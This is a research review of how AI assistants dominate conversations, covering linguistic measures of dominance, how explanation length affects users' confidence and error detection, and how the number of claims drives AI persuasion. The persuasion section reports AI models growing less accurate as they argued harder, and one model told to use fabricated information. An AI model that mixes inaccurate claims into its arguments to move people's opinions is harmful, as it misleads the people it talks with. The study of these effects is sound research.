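# Conversational dominance by AI assistants and its effect on users' own thinking

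## What it means for an assistant to dominate a conversation

Conversational dominance is one speaker's greater share of a conversation, or greater control over it. Linguists developed the idea to describe talk between people, but it also applies, with some adjustment, to talk between a person and an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT that answers typed requests in ordinary prose. In most such chats the assistant writes far more than the user, and it often supplies a finished answer before the user has worked one out. This raises the question of whether users accept answers they would otherwise have questioned, stop trying to do things they could do, or feel that the result is somebody else's.

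The person who talks more in a conversation isn't always in charge of it. A witness under cross-examination may do most of the talking while the lawyer picks every subject. Anyone judging whether an assistant dominates a chat first has to decide whether dominating means talking more or being in charge.

### Words, turns and topics

Older studies of everyday talk measured dominance by counting interruptions, changes of topic or amount of speech. *Describing Conversational Dominance* (Itakura, 2001) proposed a framework with three dimensions. Quantitative dominance is contributing more words than the other speaker. Participatory dominance is limiting the other speaker's chances to talk, for example by interrupting. Sequential dominance is controlling what the other speaker does next, and so which topics they both pursue.

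Selin (2025), in *Conversational Dominance as a Feature of Interactional Fluency*, a master's thesis on Finnish students, explains why Itakura treated how much someone talks as a sign of control. A speaker has a right to one turn at a time, and holding on to that turn keeps the other person silent, in the role of listener. Itakura defined dominance by its effects, not the speaker's intentions, so the definition can be applied to a chatbot without settling whether it intends anything. Selin's own results suggest that people may also talk more because they are more fluent. When 25 pairs of students discussed a survival puzzle in English, pairs with a larger gap in vocabulary scores tended to have more lopsided conversations, often with the stronger speaker talking more. A word count therefore partly reflects how easily a speaker produces words, which an assistant does very easily.

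Itakura ranked sequential dominance highest because it is closest to control of the topic. An opening move limits what can sensibly follow. A question calls for an answer and news calls for a comment, so whoever keeps making the opening moves decides, over many turns, what the conversation is about.

### Eight Japanese conversations

Itakura and Tsui (2004), in *Gender and conversational dominance in Japanese conversation*, applied two of the dimensions to eight pairs of first-year university students, one man and one woman in each. The pairs talked for about ten minutes on familiar subjects, and the researchers analysed roughly the last 100 turns of each conversation, counting controlling moves rather than words. A question or statement counted as successful if the other speaker gave the kind of response it called for. An interruption counted as successful only if the interrupter finished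 and the other person gave way.

The totals showed no clear gender dominance. The men succeeded with 154 of 211 opening moves (73%) and the women with 131 of 185 (71%). Only the third pair showed a significant difference, with the woman succeeding in 20 of 23 attempts and the man in 14 of 24. Eight such tests can produce one significant result by chance up to a third of the time. The man dominated on interruptions and overlaps in two pairs, and the woman in one.

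Itakura and Tsui then read three of the conversations closely and found the man dominant in all three. In the third pair, he was telling a long story about a hopeless boy he tutored. Most of the woman's questions asked him for more of the story or invited him to confirm what she had understood. These questions counted as her controlling the conversation, but they led him to talk about what he wanted to talk about. In the sixth pair, the man had lived abroad and spoke as the expert on learning English. When the woman tried to describe her own class, he said he didn't know what other classes were like, and he livened up only when she returned to his subject. In the eighth pair, the woman made most of the successful interruptions, but five of her eight showed interest in the man's story.

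The conclusion rests on Itakura and Tsui's interpretation of only three conversations. Still, the transcripts clearly show that a speaker can use the same question to take over a topic or to help develop someone else's, a difference that a tally of questions misses. A word count is cruder still, because it also omits who asked and who answered. Itakura and Tsui also stress that the women helped to create the men's dominance by asking questions, agreeing and belittling themselves.

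### The same measures in a typed chat

Conversations between people are often lopsided. Zhang, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2025), in *Time is On My Side*, measured talking time in 1,594 video calls between strangers in the United States. Many calls were split almost evenly, but in a substantial portion one person talked more than twice as long as the other. People somewhat preferred balance: 31.8% of speakers in highly balanced calls gave the top score for enjoyment, against 25.3% in highly imbalanced ones. The quieter partner's enjoyment fell as the imbalance grew. Yet speakers enjoyed calls most when the two took turns talking at length, and they rated quick back-and-forth no higher than calls that one person dominated throughout, so long turns seem to do little harm to enjoyment if both people get them.

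Users' messages to assistants are usually much shorter than the replies. *ThoughtTrace* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,155 conversations between 1,058 participants and 20 language models, along with the participants' notes on what they were thinking. The median user message was 13 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), while the median reply was about 561, partly because of how developers train the models. The median reply was therefore about 43 times as long as the median message, though the ratio within any particular conversation may differ.

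The imbalance is smaller in other collections. *Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) reports a user-to-assistant word ratio of 0.476 in longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT use, compared with 0.949 between two people. These figures are based on averages, which a few users who paste in whole documents can raise with little effect on the median. In the experiment reported in *Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (2026), users wrote 15.5% of the words with the wordiest of three assistants and 21% with the tersest. The assistant wrote more than the user in all of these collections, but the 43-to-1 ratio comes from only one of them.

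Participatory dominance hardly applies to a typed chat, because the assistant cannot interrupt the user. The user can also skim a long reply or stop reading, which weakens Itakura's argument that a long turn forces the other person to listen. On the sequential dimension, the user seems to be in charge, since the user opens the conversation, sets the task and can leave. Jin and colleagues, for example, let their participants start a new chat or end the task whenever they liked. Itakura and Tsui cite the linguist Per Linell's remark that merely answering questions may be little more than complying with conditions the other person has set. In that sense, an assistant that writes 43 times as much as the user may still be following the user's lead.

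One exchange in the same data shows why that reading can be too hasty. A participant asked for a three-day gym plan and received about 1,200 words, including an unrequested nutrition section that suggested 2,200 to 2,500 kilocalories a day. The participant complained in a private note that they hadn't asked for any of that, but in their next message they requested a five-day diet at 2,200 kilocalories. The assistant had introduced both the subject and the number, though the participant may have meant to ask about food all along. Jin and colleagues classed 57% of user messages as extending or building on an earlier task, but that label doesn't show whether the user or the assistant came up with the extension.

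Some chatbots lead the conversation in ways users notice. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for a month with "Day", a companion bot whose conversational goals the participants did not know at first. Participants decided when each chat began and ended, but some felt pushed by the bot's persistent questions on one subject and thought it was deliberately taking control when it suddenly changed the subject.

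### A job offer, answered in two ways

In an invented example, a woman tells an assistant, in 16 words, that a smaller firm has offered her a job at 15% more pay, and asks whether to take it.

In the first version, the assistant replies with 480 words. It compares pay, promotion, job security and the commute, recommends accepting, and offers to draft the letter. She writes "yes please" and receives a 120-word letter.

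In the second version, the assistant asks what she would miss about her present job. She writes that she would miss her colleagues, and that she really wants to get away from her manager. The assistant asks whether she could do that without leaving. She decides to look into a transfer before she answers the firm. By then she has written 90 words and the assistant 25.

| Measure | Long recommendation | Short exchange |
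|---|---|---|
| Quantitative: assistant's share of the words | 97% | 22% |
| Participatory: interruptions | None | None |
| Sequential: successful opening moves | One each | Assistant two, user none |
| Who supplied the considerations | Assistant | Mostly the user |

On a simple count of moves, the assistant dominates the *short* exchange. It replied to her opening question with a question, so hers failed as a controlling move, and she answered both of the assistant's questions. As with the third Japanese pair, the questions helped with her problem, but the count does not measure that.

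The sociologist Harvey Sacks, whom Itakura and Tsui quote, said that the person asking the questions seems to have "first rights to perform an operation on the ...", such as drawing a conclusion. In the long version the woman asked but the assistant drew the conclusion, and in the short version the assistant asked but she drew it. So a useful measure of sequential dominance for assistants has to record who brings in the considerations and who concludes, as well as who asks.

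This doesn't make the long version worse. She might never have thought about job security, and someone who wants to compare two salaries has good reason to be irritated by questions about her feelings.

### Offloading, deference and what may follow

Cognitive offloading is handing a mental task to an outside aid. *Cognitive Offloading*, a 2016 research review, gives the example of setting a reminder on a phone. The practice is neither good nor bad in itself. According to *A metacognitive approach to learning and performance in human-AI interaction*, an AI tool that outlines a dense article can leave a reader more mental capacity to compare claims and check assumptions. *Not all cognitive offloading is equal* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes letting an AI do the core thinking from using its output to support one's own. The study surveyed 589 students and early-career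 workers in three waves. Those who reported more of the first habit also reported more often letting the AI decide what information matters and what to conclude. Both habits brought similar immediate benefits, so users may have trouble noticing which one they are practicing. Because these findings are correlations among self-reports, they cannot establish that either habit changed anyone's abilities.

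Deference is adopting the assistant's answer without checking it by one's own reasoning. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), people defer on hard questions because they perceive the other party as more capable. Sometimes they are right to defer. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, sets out the strongest case for it. If a system is right more often than you are, combining its answer with your own opinion will on average make you less accurate, so its answer should replace your reasons altogether.

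Lange rejects that conclusion and argues that the output should count as one reason among the user's own. He still thinks people should defer by default to a system of proven reliability, unless the question lies outside its tested domain, it shows systematic errors, an equally reliable authority disagrees, or they have reasons it plausibly did not consider. The last exception applies to the woman with the job offer, because the assistant had no information about her manager. In the long version, though, nothing prompted her to think of that reason, and this kind of safeguard works only for users who still have their own reasons in mind.

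Disengagement means putting in less effort, or giving up on a task one could attempt. It often accompanies deference, but a person can defer without disengaging, for example by working hard on a problem and then dropping the result because the assistant disagrees.

Psychological ownership is the feeling that a text or an idea is one's own, regardless of who legally owns it. Pierce, Kostova and Dirks point out in *The State of Psychological Ownership* that people feel this about immaterial things as well as objects. Fraser and Kemp list three routes to it from earlier research: controlling the thing, knowing it, and investing in it. The woman who receives a finished acceptance letter can get to know it by reading it, but she has controlled little of it and invested only two words in it.

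Epistemic autonomy means forming and revising beliefs by assessing the reasons for oneself. It is compatible with taking a lot of advice. Zhu and colleagues express it as a question a person might ask: "Can I reach and stand by my own conclusions?"

### Five hypotheses

The two versions of the job-offer chat differ in length, number of claims, timing, who chose the considerations, and how much work the user did. If the woman in the long version deferred to the assistant, we could not tell from this comparison which difference was responsible, so each needs its own test.

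1. Users may take length as a sign of quality. A long reply looks thorough, and a reader who cannot judge the content may judge the bulk. If so, padding the recommendation with sentences that add nothing should make it more convincing.

2. The sheer number of claims may do the work. Four considerations are harder to check than one, and a reader who finds no fault with the first two may wave the others through. On this hypothesis padding has no effect, while packing more claims into the same number of words does.

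3. The answer may arrive before the user has thought. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* separates students who ask an AI to find weaknesses in their solution from those who request a solution before making sense of the problem. To test timing alone, an experimenter would show everyone the same recommendation, but have half of them write down their own view first.

4. The assistant may choose the considerations. Even a user who weighs pay, promotion, security and commute with great care is weighing somebody else's list. The test is to vary the list while holding its length constant, and see whether the reasons people give for their decision vary with it. This would be sequential dominance in the sense that matters most to Itakura, and it could operate in a very short reply.

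5. The user may invest less effort. With a finished letter on the screen there is little left to do, and skills or a sense of ownership that depend on doing the work may suffer. Here cause and effect can easily run the other way. Someone who has already decided not to think hard about the job offer will send a short message and welcome a long reply, so in records of ordinary chats the disengagement may come first and the imbalance second. To tell the two apart, researchers have to assign people at random to one kind of assistant or the other, and then measure what they do.

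## Longer explanations and the ability to catch errors

If users take length as a sign of quality, a longer explanation should make them more confident in an answer whether or not the answer is right. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in an early study, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). The 301 participants read questions along with a language model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct.

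GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Developers have long since replaced all three models, so their error rates are out of date. How people respond to longer text may have changed less.

### Two ways to misjudge an answer

A language model assigns probabilities to the words it might produce next, and researchers can use these to work out how confident it is in an answer. Steyvers and colleagues compared this model confidence with human confidence, meaning a participant's estimate based only on the text. The calibration gap is the difference between the two. To measure it, they used expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts the ratings into bins by confidence and checks each bin against the facts:

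$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}(B_m)-\text{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

*N* is the number of ratings, and *B*ₘ is the set of ratings in bin *m*. conf(*B*ₘ) is the average confidence in that bin, and acc(*B*ₘ) is the share of its answers that were correct. A perfectly calibrated judge has an ECE of zero. The calibration gap is the ECE of the human ratings minus the ECE of the model's own ratings.

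The discrimination gap concerns whether right answers get higher ratings than wrong ones. Its measure is the area under the curve (AUC):

$$\text{AUC}=\frac{\#\{(r,w):\,c(r)>c(w)\}}{R\times W}$$

With *R* right answers and *W* wrong ones, there are *R* × *W* ways to pair a right answer *r* with a wrong answer *w*. The top line counts the pairs in which confidence was higher in the right answer, *c*(*r*), than in the wrong one, *c*(*w*). The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. The discrimination gap is the model's AUC minus the participants'.

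Suppose a user rates 40 answers. She is 90% confident in 30 of them, of which 18 are right, and 50% confident in the other 10, of which 5 are right. Her ECE is 30/40 × 0.30 + 10/40 × 0 = 0.225. Her AUC, counting ties as half, is 0.54, barely better than guessing. If longer explanations led her to add five points to every rating, her ECE would rise to 0.275 but her AUC would stay the same, meaning she would be no better at spotting errors.

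### Nine words or a hundred

In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the models' default explanations. The models' own confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' judgments did so less well, with AUCs of 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59. Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, though the choice of questions probably explains some of this. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, and GPT-3.5 answered only 55% of them correctly and PaLM 2 only 50%, so anyone who assumed that a chatbot usually gets exam questions right would look overconfident.

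The second experiment, with the other 179 participants, varied the length of the explanations. For long explanations, the researchers gave the model no instruction about length. For short ones, they told it to use as few words as possible. A third version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The long explanations had a median of 115 words from GPT-3.5, 64 from PaLM 2 and 95 from GPT-4o. The short ones had medians of 34, 24 and 24, and the statements without reasons had a median of 9. Each participant saw a given question only once, and the researchers balanced the versions across participants so that the hard questions weren't concentrated at one length.

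Long explanations produced higher confidence than short ones, with a Bayes factor of 25, meaning that the data were 25 times as likely if length made a difference as if it didn't. (This measures the strength of the evidence, not the size of the effect.) Short explanations produced higher confidence than bare statements, with a Bayes factor above 100. But the added text didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the data were about four times as likely if there was no difference between them as if there was one.

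Steyvers and colleagues conclude that participants read shallowly and used length as a cue. The experiment doesn't quite establish that, because a model told to use as few words as possible also leaves out reasons. One question asked what two carts have in common after they collide and stick together. The short, confident explanation gave only one reason for answering "velocity", and it was physically incorrect. The long one added that the carts' different masses ruled out equal momentum and equal kinetic energy, so a careful reader could reasonably find it more convincing.

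That reader would still have had trouble with other questions, because the model wrote its reasons to support whichever answer it had already chosen. Most participants couldn't check those reasons. When they overruled GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. So participants may have weighed the reasons carefully and still gained nothing from having more of them.

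Participants did pay attention to hedging, and were much less confident in answers worded "I am not sure" than in those worded "I am somewhat sure". When the researchers kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's actual confidence, both gaps narrowed. The participants' own answers to the exam questions did not improve, since knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't tell them the correct one.

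### Is a medium length best?

*Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (Friedman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concluded instead that people catch the most errors in texts of medium length. The 24 participants, working professionals mostly from the United States and Britain, judged 15 ChatGPT analyses of items from the Watson-Glaser test of critical thinking. Eight were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed only the final conclusion to make it wrong.

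One of the test's questions is whether a statement about free speech in modern democracies depends on an assumption about the past. In the analysis, the answer is "no" because the statement contains nothing about history. To plant an error in an item like this, one would keep the argument but change the conclusion to "yes". An attentive reader could catch the contradiction without outside knowledge, which wasn't possible for most participants in the earlier experiment.

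The analyses ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into thirds by length. Their statistical model gave these estimates:

| Length | Accepted a correct analysis | Accepted a flawed analysis | Noticed the flaw (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 75% | 25% (13–42%) |
| Medium | 81% | 46% | 54% (36–71%) |
| Long | 80% | 69% | 31% (17–49%) |

With short analyses, participants accepted flawed ones about as often as correct ones. Only at medium length was there a wide difference.

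But only seven items were flawed, so at least one of the three explanation lengths had no more than two of them. Each item also appeared at only one length, so the medium-length items may simply have contained the most obvious contradictions. The statistical model allows for some questions being harder than others, but with so few flawed items it can hardly separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of length. Steyvers and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same question at different lengths to different people.

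The intervals also overlap, though that alone doesn't rule out a real difference. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the estimates as independent, gives a p-value of about 0.02 for the difference between medium and short, and about 0.07 for the difference between medium and long. Neither is strong evidence in a study that makes several such comparisons. In the result's favour, Friedman and colleagues had predicted it, based on an earlier experiment in which a moderate amount of AI help with note-taking led to better test scores than a large amount.

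Even if the pattern is real, it may not apply to ordinary chats. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, the AI's first message averaged 445 words under the standard instructions, about three times the length of the longest analysis that Friedman's participants read. The median reply in Jin and colleagues' collection, at 561 tokens, is probably about as long as that first message. Friedman's study is therefore too weak a basis for setting a chatbot's word limit. Its more dependable finding is that participants did worse on flawed analyses than on correct ones at every length, even though each flawed analysis contradicted itself.

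### Reasons, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) varied the explanation separately from the answer. Each of their 308 participants answered eight difficult factual questions with the help of "Theta", a fictional AI that was right half the time. One question was whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. The researchers had ChatGPT write a one-paragraph explanation for both the right and the wrong answer, then made a second version of each with only the answer. For four of the eight questions, Theta's answer also came with three links to real and mostly accurate sources.

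| What Theta showed | Participant correct when Theta was right | Participant correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 22% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 17% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 32% |
| All three | 80% | 23% |

An explanation made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. When Theta was wrong, though, the increase was fairly small, from 78% of participants without an explanation to 83% with one. Some of those who agreed with a wrong answer would have got the question wrong anyway, because Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study missed.

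The explanation had a larger effect on people's confidence and on whether they intended to ask more questions. When the answer was wrong and had no sources, the explanation raised their confidence from 4.9 to 5.5 on a seven-point scale. The share who said they would ask a follow-up question fell from 65% to 28%. An assistant that explains itself in full may therefore lead users to stop asking questions early, even when another question would have exposed a mistake.

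Sources helped people resist wrong answers, but they helped much less when the answer also included an explanation. Most participants, 189 of the 308, never clicked on a link. When Theta gave a wrong answer with links, participants were right 37% of the time if they clicked on one and 24% if they didn't. People who click may be more careful to begin with, so the links may not account for the whole difference.

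Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which means Brazil has roughly half the continent's population. Participants were correct 30% of the time with the contradictory explanations and 17% with the consistent ones. They were correct about 27% of the time without any explanation, so a contradiction seems to have done little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect. The comparison depends on three questions that the researchers didn't choose for this purpose, so the difference could also come from the questions themselves.

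Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, planted errors in some AI explanations and asked 800 people whether the reasoning contained one. Each person read one explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text. They reported an error in 69% of the explanations with a contradiction, 66% of those with an invented detail and 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 16% of the sound explanations, so the true detection rates are somewhat lower. Confident wording such as "it is evident that" cut the odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording, but had no clear effect on whether people agreed with the verdict.

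The low figure for missing steps matters for long replies. A close reader can find a contradiction in the text but not a consideration that was left out, and a long explanation may give the impression that nothing is missing. Park and colleagues didn't vary length, so this effect of length is still a guess. It would apply to the woman with the job offer, who received a long recommendation that never mentioned her manager.

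### Confidence among AI judges

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, report that two language models, rather than people, grew more confident in their wrong judgments as they were shown more information. The models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, estimated how far off a forecast of a household's weekly electricity use was likely to be. Their average confidence in wrong judgments rose from 3.46 out of 5 with only the basic data to 3.90 with everything, including a written explanation, while accuracy hardly changed. Most of the rise came with the additional numbers, and the written explanation added no significant increase beyond them.

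The next experiment is more useful, at least in its design. Some of the language models acting as judges received an explanation written for a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 with no explanation, 3.90 with the irrelevant one and 3.95 with the real one, and the difference between the two explanations wasn't significant. If people reacted the same way, that would be good evidence that the mere presence of text raises confidence. But language models are known to be biased towards longer texts when they judge, so they can't stand in for human readers here.

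### When readers are not impressed

People don't always consider a longer explanation better. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1 that were right half the time. One group also saw the full reasoning trace, the long working-out the model produces before it answers. Participants called the trace helpful in 57% of cases, compared with 83% for an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer. They accepted the answer 87% of the time when they found the trace helpful, and only 36% when they didn't. Participants seem to have been less likely to accept an answer when it came with a long text they couldn't follow.

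Palod and colleagues describe the traces as persuasive but not informative, though their own figures suggest that the traces helped a little. Participants who saw the trace accepted 75% of right answers, against 60% for those who saw only the answer, while both groups accepted 54% of wrong ones. With only about 25 people in each group, both interpretations are uncertain.

Other studies found that explanations had no effect on confidence. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, people were equally confident in their decisions with and without an explanation of the AI's verdict. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that explanations changed neither how much advice people accepted nor their confidence. However, eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be checking.

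In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that many people trusted the worse of two answers when it was clearer, more detailed or more actionable. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants' accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the AI's answer, and was 49% after they then saw an explanation. Their confidence rose as the task went on.

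The evidence best supports a limited version of "length is read as quality". Adding a paragraph of reasons to a bare answer often makes people more confident and more willing to agree, but it helps them much less to spot a wrong answer, especially when they lack the knowledge to check the reasons. It's less clear that length itself causes this, because none of these experiments gave people the same reasons with and without padding, and the detail that Łajewska and Balog's participants liked is not the same as length. The evidence for an ideal medium length is weak. Hardly any of this work tested explanations as long as an ordinary chat reply, where readers may start to skim or lose track of the argument. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in an AI tutor's reply to a confused student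 was associated with about 20% lower odds that the student then showed understanding, though harder problems may have drawn longer replies.

The content of a longer explanation probably matters more than its length. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people check claims with help from GPT-3.5. When its explanation was wrong, they were right 35% of the time, compared with 49% for people who had no help. Showing them one argument that the claim was true and another that it was false significantly reduced this overreliance, though people did no better overall than with passages from Wikipedia. When Palod and colleagues presented arguments for and against answers to the exam problems, acceptance of wrong answers fell from 54% to 47%, a difference that could be due to chance.

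## Whether more words or more claims change people's minds

Adding a paragraph of reasons to an answer makes people more confident in it, but because the paragraph adds both words and claims, their effects are hard to separate. They are easier to separate in research on persuasion, because several teams have counted the claims in AI conversations and measured how far people's opinions moved. In most of these experiments, people had an opinion before the chat, and the AI was instructed to change it.

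Claim density here means the number of checkable factual claims per 100 words. For example, "The new office is 40 minutes away by train" is a checkable claim, but "This is a big decision, and it's natural to feel torn" isn't, even though it is longer.

### Arguing with and without facts

In the first study in *Just the Facts*, 1,290 American adults described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 restated the belief in one sentence, and participants rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 to 100. They then chatted with GPT-4 for three rounds and rated the sentence again.

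The researchers randomly varied GPT-4's instructions. In the baseline version, it argued against the theory, starting from the participant's own reasons. In the Concise version, it did the same in as few words as possible. In the No Facts version, it had to persuade without evidence, reasoning or alternative explanations, although it still said the theory was false. In another version, labelled "Inform only" here, it described the state of the evidence and had no instruction to persuade.

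Another model later extracted the factual claims from every message. Baseline conversations averaged 26.2 claims in 1,226 words, or about 2.1 claims per 100 words.

| Version | AI's words | Claims | Claims per 100 words | Fall in belief, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,226 | 26.2 | 2.1 | 10.9 (8.7–13.1) |
| Inform only | 1,340 | 33.2 | 2.5 | 11.6 (7.9–15.3) |
| Concise | 588 | 17.7 | 3.0 | 13.8 (9.6–18.1) |
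| No Facts | 829 | 7.1 | 0.9 | 3.8 (1.4–6.3) |

Words without arguments seem to do very little to change people's beliefs. No Facts conversations were 41% longer than Concise ones but reduced belief only about a quarter as much. Some of that reduction might have happened anyway, since belief fell by 1.4 points in a later control group that chatted about unrelated subjects such as cats and dogs. One participant believed that the US government had orchestrated the September 11 attacks. GPT-4 asked this person to imagine the heartache of the victims' families, and their belief rating stayed at 60.

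The effect of claim density is harder to determine. The three-point gap between Concise and the baseline could easily be chance, even though the four versions rank in the same order by claim density and by belief change. The study also had four versions that changed only the framing of the chat or the way the researchers measured belief. Their densities were all between 2.2 and 2.3, yet the average fall in belief ranged from 9.1 to 13.3 points. The study could reliably detect only differences of six or seven points, more than half of the baseline effect.

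The instructions for the No Facts version ruled out reasoning as well as facts, so its failure shows that people need some kind of argument, but it doesn't show that they need many facts. Across 1,963 conversations, the number of specific factual claims had essentially no relationship with belief change. Belief fell further in conversations with a larger share of inferences, such as the point that thousands of people would have had to keep the moon landing secret for 50 years. These comparisons aren't experimental, and GPT-4 may have produced more facts for people who kept objecting, which would hide a real effect. Still, they don't support the idea that each extra fact helps.

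In a second study, with 903 participants and the newer GPT-5.2, some people read a single tailored message instead of having a conversation. The message contained about 19 claims and reduced belief by 11.8 points, compared with 44 claims and 14.6 points for a full conversation. The 25 additional claims and two more rounds of discussion added an estimated three points at most, and perhaps nothing.

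### Counting claims in political conversations

The evidence that making more claims changes people's minds comes mainly from research on political persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with one of 19 language models for about nine minutes on average, and rated the statement again. The statements covered 707 issues and included both left-leaning and right-leaning positions. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or presenting as much evidence as possible.

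The evidence strategy worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim in a conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. The researchers measured "information density" as claims per conversation, not per 100 words. Strategies that produce more claims may also produce longer replies, so length could explain part of the relationship.

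The figure of 0.30 points per claim doesn't carry over well to conspiracy beliefs. Concise conversations had 8.5 fewer claims than baseline ones, so at that rate they should have reduced belief by about 2.6 points less. Instead, they reduced it by an estimated 2.7 points more, with an interval from 1.5 points less to 6.9 points more. One likely reason is that each additional claim has less effect. The average political conversation contained only 5.6 claims, and going from five to ten may matter far more than going from 18 to 26.

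Hackenburg and colleagues also compared conversations with a fixed 200-word message. Conversation was 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o and 52% more with GPT-4.5. The message therefore achieved roughly 70% of the conversation's effect with GPT-4o and two thirds with GPT-4.5, not far below the 79% estimated for conspiracy beliefs. Conversations contain more words, more claims and more back-and-forth, and neither study shows which of these accounts for the difference.

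The persuasive conversations were less accurate. Overall, a search-enabled model rated 81% of the AI's claims as accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the evidence strategy, it made more than 25 claims per conversation, up from fewer than ten, but the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the combinations of model, training and strategy that the researchers expected to be most persuasive, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

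The false claims may be a by-product of making so many claims, and may not themselves persuade people. To test this, the researchers told one model to use fabricated information. It became no more persuasive, but its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, so the test was weak. A comparison across all the conditions provides better support. Inaccurate claims had no additional association with persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

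### An AI held to human speed

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, directly varied how much an AI argued. They had people discuss one of ten British policy questions by text with an AI or a human, without telling them which. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had researched the topics and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

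Debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half to write each one, while the AI averaged 294 words and replied in less than a second. In a second study, the researchers limited some of the AI systems to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Those systems made about 12 claims per conversation instead of about 37, and their persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, to the level of debaters who had received eight hours of coaching.

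The slower, restricted AI made more claims per word but was less persuasive. Multiplying the average message length by the average number of turns gives about 1,900 words for the unrestricted AI and 350 for the restricted one, or roughly 1.9 and 3.4 claims per 100 words. Greater density apparently can't make up for a very large loss of content, although the Concise conversations about conspiracies remained persuasive despite a smaller loss.

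This experiment changed words, claims and waiting time together, so it doesn't show which of them mattered. Hackenburg and colleagues offer two further pieces of evidence that the number of claims did. When they put the numbers of claims and words in the same statistical model, claims had the stronger association with persuasion. The restriction also lowered people's ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned by about 12 points each, roughly twice as much as it lowered their enjoyment or their sense that the other party understood them.

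The number of claims doesn't fully explain how persuasive the coached debaters were. Coaching increased their claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of between four and five. The restricted AI made more than twice as many claims in messages of similar length but was no more persuasive than they were. Perhaps skilled debaters choose better claims, or perhaps claims only matter in large numbers.

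The researchers give three possible explanations for why the number might matter, and their data can't decide between them:

- Each claim may add a little to the case.
- A longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing.
- People may take the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the arguments themselves.

### The same arguments in more words

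None of these experiments kept the arguments the same and added only words. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, came close, although they were studying something else. Their 407 participants read that experts had recommended setting aside money for the risks of a flood-barrier project in an invented city. GPT-5.4 then gave everyone the same prepared arguments against the experts' view. For half the participants, it explained the arguments with analogies from the person's work, studies or hobbies. With the analogies, answers averaged 119 words instead of 98, and the extra words had no bearing on the budget.

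Adding analogies made the assistant's answers longer but had no clear effect on how persuasive they were across both tones. When the assistant used a neutral tone, the longer answers were less persuasive. Confidence in the experts fell by 4.4 points with the analogies and 11.5 points without them. When the assistant added praise and emojis, the longer answers did somewhat better, but that difference could be chance. One explanation the researchers suggest is that irrelevant material dilutes the relevant arguments.

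They also added answer length to their statistical model, where it didn't predict the change in confidence (p = 0.38). This null result is weak evidence about length in general, because the analogies were what made the answers long. There were hardly any long answers without analogies or short answers with them, and among answers of the same kind, length typically varied by only five to nine words around the average. The model therefore can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the analogies, and the negative effect of the analogies in the neutral tone also stopped being significant once length was added. A difference of 21 words is also very small compared with the difference between 54 and 294.

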